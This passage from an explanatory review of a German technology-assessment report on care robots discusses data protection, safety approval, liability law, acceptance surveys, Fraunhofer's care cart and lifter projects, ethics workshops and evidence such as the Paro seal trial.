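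- **Certification.** An operator can voluntarily have its data processing certified for three years. Richter would have preferred separate certificates for the manufacturer's product and the operator's procedures. There was also a risk that firms would go to whichever certification body made the lowest demands.

Both instruments are aimed at the operator, although the manufacturer knows far more about the robot. Richter therefore advises care homes to buy a robot only if the manufacturer has already assessed its risks.

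Kehl finished his report just before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, and he expected the courts to work out the details. In December 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled that anyone who relies on the exception for health care also needs one of the regulation's general legal grounds. A home that uses robots therefore needs both the care contract and the health care exception, as Richter had assumed. European data protection authorities approved the first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy, in 2022, but neither the regulation, the ruling nor the seal settles what a care robot may record in a bedroom.

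### Safety approval

In 2018, the manufacturers of most care robots checked their own products and attached the European CE mark themselves. Only medical devices, including robots that give out medication or compensate for a disability, faced stricter rules, with independent assessment for the riskier ones. Kehl doubted that this division made sense, since a robot without a medical purpose can also injure a frail person.

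Manufacturers could follow ISO 13482, a 2014 international standard for personal care robots. Under the standard, robot arms should be light, so that they do less damage in a collision, and a robot's autonomy should be limited if its sensors and software are not reliable enough. There were no comparable standards for protecting robots against hackers. Care homes had to check their robots regularly but could largely decide how often, so Kehl raised the idea of fixed inspections.

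The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, partly addresses his concern. It requires independent assessment when a machine's safety functions depend on self-learning software. The requirement does not cover robots that use such software only for conversation or planning, so some manufacturers will still assess their own products.

### Who pays when a robot injures someone

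Suppose a robot drops a resident while lifting her out of bed. To get compensation from the home under the 2018 rules, she had to prove that the home had breached a duty, such as maintaining the robot, and that the breach had caused her injury. If the robot had always managed this task before, a court might have inferred that it had been poorly maintained. If the robot had instead hit her in the corridor, Richter sees nothing that would point to a mistake by the home.

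She could also sue the manufacturer, which is liable for defective products even when it is not at fault. But she had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This is very hard with complex software, and harder still when the robot learned the harmful behaviour after its sale. The manufacturer chose the learning algorithm and the sensors, but did not teach the robot that behaviour. If the robot had learned it from the resident herself, a court might have held her partly responsible.

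Kehl calls these obstacles almost insurmountable. He sees promise in making operators liable without fault, as German law already does with car keepers. An injured resident would then only have to show that the robot caused the harm. This seems fair, since the operator benefits from the robot and could still seek repayment from the manufacturer if it was defective. But high liability risks could deter care homes from using robots at all, so Kehl discusses caps on liability and compulsory insurance. He sees little point in making robots themselves liable, because they own nothing and a person or company would have to provide the money anyway.

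The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is meant to make claims against manufacturers easier. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Robots already on the market by then remain under the old rules. The German government adopted a bill for a new Product Liability Act in December 2025.

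The directive deals with several of the problems Richter described. It treats software as a product and makes a product's ability to learn a factor in whether it is defective. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, provided the claimant shows this is likely.

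But the directive does not introduce the operator liability that Kehl had in mind. If the robot was not defective but the home used it in an unsuitable place or left it unsupervised, the resident still has to prove that the home was at fault.

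## Case studies, user research and robots in use

The legal questions about care robots were still largely theoretical in 2018 because so few of the robots were in use. Engineers presented HelpMate, a hospital transport robot, in the early 1990s, at about the same time as Handy 1, a feeding aid for people with cerebral palsy. More than 25 years later, Kehl writes, developers had built a wide range of prototypes but had little success on the market. Even Paro, the robot seal, was in only about 50 German care homes, while robot vacuum cleaners, which Kehl puts at roughly the same technical level, sold in the millions.

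Kehl concludes that technical difficulty alone cannot explain the gap. He and other technology assessment researchers think developers mostly built what was feasible and paid too little attention to what people in care and their carers needed. The history of Care-O-bot fits this explanation. Its developers at Fraunhofer tested it as a butler, a communication platform and a fall detector for people living at home. But the fourth version, presented in 2015, was first used in electronics stores, where an armless model called Paul guides customers to the goods.

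The comparison with vacuum cleaners proves less than it seems to. Floors are much alike, and the person who buys the vacuum cleaner also benefits from it. Paro, one of the simplest care robots, costs several thousand euros, and a care home has to find staff time to use it well. In the 2018 Bundestag report, Kehl gives technical hurdles more weight, since robots that grip and lift were not yet safe and reliable enough for everyday surroundings. Technical difficulty may therefore explain why the complex machines were missing, while a poor fit with people's needs may explain why the simple ones sold slowly.

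Cost is a third explanation, and it may be the strongest for equipment that care homes have to buy. The report cites a 2011 study by Hägele and colleagues, who estimated that a home needed at least 200 beds to afford robots such as an automated care cart or lifter. Only 126 of Germany's 11,029 care homes were that large. The researchers expected manufacturers to sell at most five to ten carts and six lifters a year, so a robot could fail commercially even if it met a real need.

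### Surveys of acceptance

Kehl found few German studies of whether people would accept care robots. One of the most thorough was a 2011 study by Sibylle Meyer, who surveyed 192 people, including 110 older people and 50 care workers. The results, as the report gives them, were:

| Response | Older people | Care workers |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of service robots for older people | 56% | 50% |
| Reject them | 40% | 8% |
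| Doubt that they would work | almost 90% | 38% |
| Find them uncanny | 66% | 14% |
| Approve of emotional robots such as Paro | 43% | 72% |

The older people were more divided than the care workers and much less keen on Paro. However, the sample was not representative, and 8 percent of 50 care workers is only four people.

Meyer also asked 20 older people about particular uses. They liked household robots and devices that would make them more independent at home, such as robotic wheelchairs. They had hardly any objection to automated logistics away from patients. But they rejected robots that work close to patients in care homes, fetching things or lifting people. The exception was intimate care, where they welcomed robotic help with tasks they found embarrassing.

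Other surveys broadly confirmed these findings. Hülsken-Giesler and Remmers conclude that acceptance falls as robots come closer to personal care, and turns into clear rejection when they are meant to replace people. The answers on intimate care show that this is only a rough rule, since some people would rather have a machine than a stranger help them with it.

Kehl doubts that general surveys are very informative, because most respondents have never used a care robot and have to judge an imagined one. The results also depend heavily on the wording. In a 2015 survey for the research ministry, a quarter of respondents could imagine robots caring for them. In a 2016 survey by the polling institute forsa, 83 percent could imagine using a robot at home to stay there longer in old age. The two results are compatible, since wanting a helper at home is different from wanting a robot as one's carer.

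### The intelligent care cart

Kehl's report follows the development of two machines to show what it takes to base a design on users' needs. Both accounts come from Graf and Röhricht, whose Fraunhofer institute was developing the machines, so the accounts are good evidence of how the engineers worked but not independent evidence that the machines help.

The care cart grew out of WiMi-Care, a publicly funded project that ran from 2008 to 2011. Researchers spent a week in a home for the elderly, where they followed two trained nurses through their shifts and tried some of the work themselves. They interviewed residents, therapists and managers, then checked their impressions with a group of six care workers. The staff had mixed feelings about robots. They mainly wanted relief from routine work that didn't involve residents, such as transport.

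The team then drew up twelve illustrated scenarios with fictional carers and residents. After discussions with developers, staff and residents, four remained, which the team tried out in practice. Care-O-bot served water and offered games, while a driverless vehicle called Casero carried laundry and patrolled the corridors at night.

In the laundry test, most carers had to lift the washing above their shoulders or even their heads because the developers had mounted the container 1.6 metres above the floor. The height made no difference to the developers, and the carers had not thought to specify it when they discussed the drawings.

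In a separate workshop in 2009, care staff helped sketch a cart that would follow a nurse, open the right drawer and display patient records. Engineers later gave it a robot arm for restocking, then considered moving the arm to the storeroom, where several carts could share it. They eventually dropped the arm from the cart because care homes could not afford it.

The prototype cart came out of SeRoDi, a project that ran from 2014 to 2018 with about 2.5 million euros of public money. It drives to where staff need it, avoids obstacles and carries supplies. Carers use a tablet to record what they take, although the cart was eventually supposed to do this itself.

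One hospital and two care facilities were testing the cart when Kehl finished his report. The researchers planned trials of about two months, with surveys of workload and an analysis of how staff divide their time. These are the right things to measure, because they could show whether nurses use any time they save to be with residents. But the report contains no trial results, so the time savings were still unproven.

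### The multifunctional person lifter

The lifter was meant to solve a clearer problem. Care workers told the engineers that they often didn't use ordinary lifters because the machines were bulky and hard to steer around corners, and staff first had to fetch them and attach slings. Patients were also often afraid of the lifters, which were nicknamed "gallows" because of their large frames.

The engineers designed a compact machine that lifts a person from below, under the knees and shoulders. At first they wanted it to roll out a cloth under the patient, but this would have required three arms. In their cheaper solution, the patient lies permanently on a cloth with loops, so two arms are enough. They also chose less precise motors than those in industrial robots, since moving a person does not require millimetre accuracy.

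The lifter was meant to drive to the room by itself, but a nurse would control it inside the room and whenever it carried someone. The reasons for this division are technical as well as ethical. The safety scanners mainly cover the floor, so they could miss an arm hanging out of the cloth.

The engineers found no industrial partner, so Fraunhofer paid for the first prototype itself. By 2018 it was still a mechanical model without sensors, too undeveloped to use with people. The design addresses many of the staff's complaints, but nobody knew whether patients would find it less frightening or whether it would reduce the strain on nurses' backs.

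### Needs-oriented development

Kehl draws a general method from WiMi-Care and later projects. It has three elements:

1. **An interdisciplinary needs survey.** Researchers study the lives and problems of future users, ideally before anyone has decided what kind of device to build. This requires social scientists and nursing scientists as well as engineers.
2. **Participatory design.** Users discuss and change the proposed solutions, for example with the help of illustrated scenarios.
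3. **Repeated feedback.** Developers check each version against the original needs, from the first idea to the pilot application, and take technical limits and costs into account.

WiMi-Care itself did not fully meet the first condition. The partners had decided from the start to adapt existing robots, and Graf and Röhricht acknowledge that some scenarios fit the technical constraints better than the needs identified in the survey. If a home needs more night staff, a project that already has a robot for patrolling corridors is unlikely to provide them.

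Kehl sees this problem in research policy. He calls needs orientation an elastic term and doubts that a programme meant to make Germany a leading supplier of care technology leaves much room for asking whether a non-technical solution would be better. The case studies support him, since both projects explored how robots could help and neither compared them with alternatives such as hiring more assistants. He therefore wants people in care, their relatives and care organisations to have a say in the aims of research programmes as well as the design of individual machines.

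Graf and Röhricht also say that ethics played only a small part in their projects. They thought many ethical debates about care robots were far-fetched, because in their designs a person stays in control of all direct contact with patients. Kehl agrees that the debate is too speculative, but he doesn't accept that a clear division of labour resolves the ethical questions. Even a cart can change how nurses work, and the nurses who discussed it noticed this.

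They did so at a one-day workshop that used a shortened version of MEESTAR, a method Arne Manzeschke and colleagues developed for assessing technology in care. Participants examine a specific device under seven headings: care, self-determination, safety, justice, privacy, participation and self-image. They consider its effects on individuals, organisations and society, and rate each problem on a four-step scale from harmless to unacceptable.

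Participants found few reasons to reject the cart outright, but staff feared that it could be used to monitor them, and that care would become too standardised if a robot chose the supplies. For the test phase, the developers assigned each cart to one carer and collected no personal data. They postponed dealing with some other concerns until series production.

MEESTAR can change a design, at least in small ways. It cannot be used to decide whether a robot should exist, and its inventors do not intend it for that. Kehl notes that in MEESTAR workshops, professional ethicists become moderators and the participants make the judgements. The choice of participants is therefore crucial. The workshop on the cart did not include all the project's partners, which Graf and Röhricht later regretted. A person with advanced dementia could hardly take part in such a workshop.

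### The Collingridge dilemma and lighthouse projects

Such a workshop is hard to time because people can steer a technology most easily before they know its effects, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. The staff who discussed the cart could still influence its design, but they had to guess how it would affect their work. After ten years of routine use they would know, but by then a hospital might have rebuilt its storerooms around the cart.

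Kehl supports lighthouse projects as a way to gain experience early and on a small scale. In these projects, selected care facilities try out simple robots that are already useful without all their planned functions. Researchers could then study how the robots affect care, while residents, relatives, insurers and politicians could discuss a machine they had seen. Developers would add more complex functions later if society wanted them.

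The idea of pilot facilities came from the engineers Graf and Röhricht, who want them to act as role models and show others how to use an innovation. Kehl instead stresses the need for protected places to run open-ended experiments. These aims can conflict, because a facility meant to be imitated has a reason to play down its failures. Publishing all the results, including those of abandoned trials, would reduce the problem, although Kehl does not propose this.

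In early 2018, the research ministry set up four care practice centres to test technology in normal operation. Kehl welcomed them but considered them only part of the answer. He also wanted a broad public debate on what role automation should have in care, including whether to use it at all. He thought this was a task for politics, since ethicists could inform the debate but not decide it.

### The 2019 expert meeting

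The Bundestag's research committee discussed the report with experts on 20 February 2019, and Kehl gave the introduction. According to TAB's published abstracts, the speakers largely agreed that robots should assist carers. Bettina-Johanna Krings, a technology assessment researcher at ITAS, called this common sense in the field. She also warned that technology can change the ideals of care by favouring whatever is efficient and easy to measure.

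Graf said trials had confirmed the usefulness and basic acceptance of some research robots. But she called for larger trials that measure efficiency, job satisfaction and workload, and for public funding for them, because care facilities usually cannot afford them. A year after Kehl's report, the developers themselves still considered the evidence too limited for routine use.

Hülsken-Giesler disagreed with the popular idea of confining robots to logistics and paperwork because he thought it would waste their potential. Kehl's report also doesn't rule out robots that work close to the body on principle, and it adopts Hülsken-Giesler and Remmers's view that each use needs its own assessment. But Hülsken-Giesler also wanted to keep considering alternatives until someone had shown that technology actually frees time for care.

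Oliver Bendel, who edited the book containing Kehl's chapter, expected well-designed robots to strengthen the personal autonomy of people in care. He was more worried about the carers, who might lose variety in their work and some freedom to set their own priorities. He suggested that people could state in an advance directive whether they want robots to treat or care for them. This would usefully supplement Kehl's right of veto for people who later develop dementia.

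Funding was less disputed than before. Christine Weiß, who spoke about research funding, estimated that 8 to 10 million euros of current public funding went to care robots. The research ministry was planning a further programme of about 20 million euros, including a separate project to assess the robots from a nursing science perspective. This partly addressed Kehl's criticism that support was sporadic and lacked a strategy.

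Practitioners had little time to respond. Alexander Huhn of the Catholic charity Caritas and Peter Tackenberg of the nurses' association DBfK shared a 15-minute slot with Meyer, while Graf had 15 minutes to herself. This was a poor allocation for a debate about starting from the needs of carers. Nursing staff's clearest objections are still those from the cart workshop, about surveillance and standardised care.

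### The Potsdam citizens' declaration

In 2024, a group of citizens held a debate similar to the one Kehl had asked for. Researchers contacted 3,500 people in Potsdam and selected 25, who met over three weekends, questioned experts of their choice and wrote their own conclusions. The result is Universität Potsdam's *Erklärung Potsdamer Bürgerinnen und Bürger zur Robotik in der Altenpflege* (2024), a declaration by 21 citizens aged 21 to 75. The Federal Ministry of Health funded the project and was to receive the declaration, which the researchers planned to use in drafting ethical guidelines.

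The citizens agree with Kehl on the main points. They say robots must never replace human care, and care providers should use social robots only if they are proven to benefit both carers and the people they care for. They also hope robots will take over repetitive work, leaving more time for personal attention. They did not aim for a consensus, and their views on robots still differed at the end.

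They consider it necessary to press ahead with introducing social robots, as long as other ways of improving care do not suffer, whereas Kehl had left open whether society should want care robots at all. The organisers may have influenced this by asking only what people should bear in mind when using social robots. Kehl had criticised earlier discussions for also being limited to how robots should be used.

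The citizens also want developers to pay more attention to care at home. In 2021, only 16 percent of people in need of care lived in care homes, while relatives alone looked after 51 percent at home. Kehl had expected complex robots to be used first in care homes, where it is easier to adapt the rooms, maintain the machines and keep them in regular use. He may well be right about what is practical, but robots that work only in care homes would not help most people who need care.

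A group of 21 volunteers cannot represent the country, and this one concentrated on social robots, so its opinions are of little use for judging carts or lifters. They are valuable mainly because the members, unlike the respondents in most surveys, had time to learn about the subject first.

### Measured effects

The Potsdam citizens found the research on social robots inadequate. According to their declaration, most studies came from settings close to industry and looked at short-term effects. They called for independent, long-term studies that also look for harm, such as residents changing their behaviour because they feel constantly watched.

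The promises made for Paro, a robotic seal, differ from its measured effects. Anna Grohmann of Wolfsburg AG presented the seal at the 2019 meeting and said that it improved communication and social behaviour and had proved itself thousands of times worldwide. Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested it more strictly in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), a randomised trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. One group had Paro for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks, another had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and a third received only usual care.

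Residents given the working seal looked at it and talked to it more than residents given the switched-off one. On video recordings, they also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who received only usual care. But the working seal was no better than the switched-off one at improving mood or reducing agitation, and scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the three groups. Much of the benefit may come from having something soft to hold, which a care home can buy for far less than a robot.

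The residents in the trial used the Paro seal without a carer to guide the session. Kehl values Paro mainly as a way to get carers and patients to interact. The trial doesn't test that use, which might work better but would also take up staff time.

The best evidence on staffing comes from Japan. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka compared nursing homes in regions with different subsidies for robots. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and found it easier to keep staff. This counts against the fear that robots inevitably lead to staff cuts. But monitoring systems were the most common type of robot, and the study measured jobs rather than how much time staff spent with residents.

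In Germany, progress has been slow even on logistics, the task that care staff most wanted to hand over. The MuRoC project was still developing a logistics robot for care settings in 2026, 17 years after care staff helped to sketch the first intelligent cart. Kehl expected simple, specialised machines to come before all-round robot carers. That has held up well, but even the simple machines have taken longer than their developers hoped.
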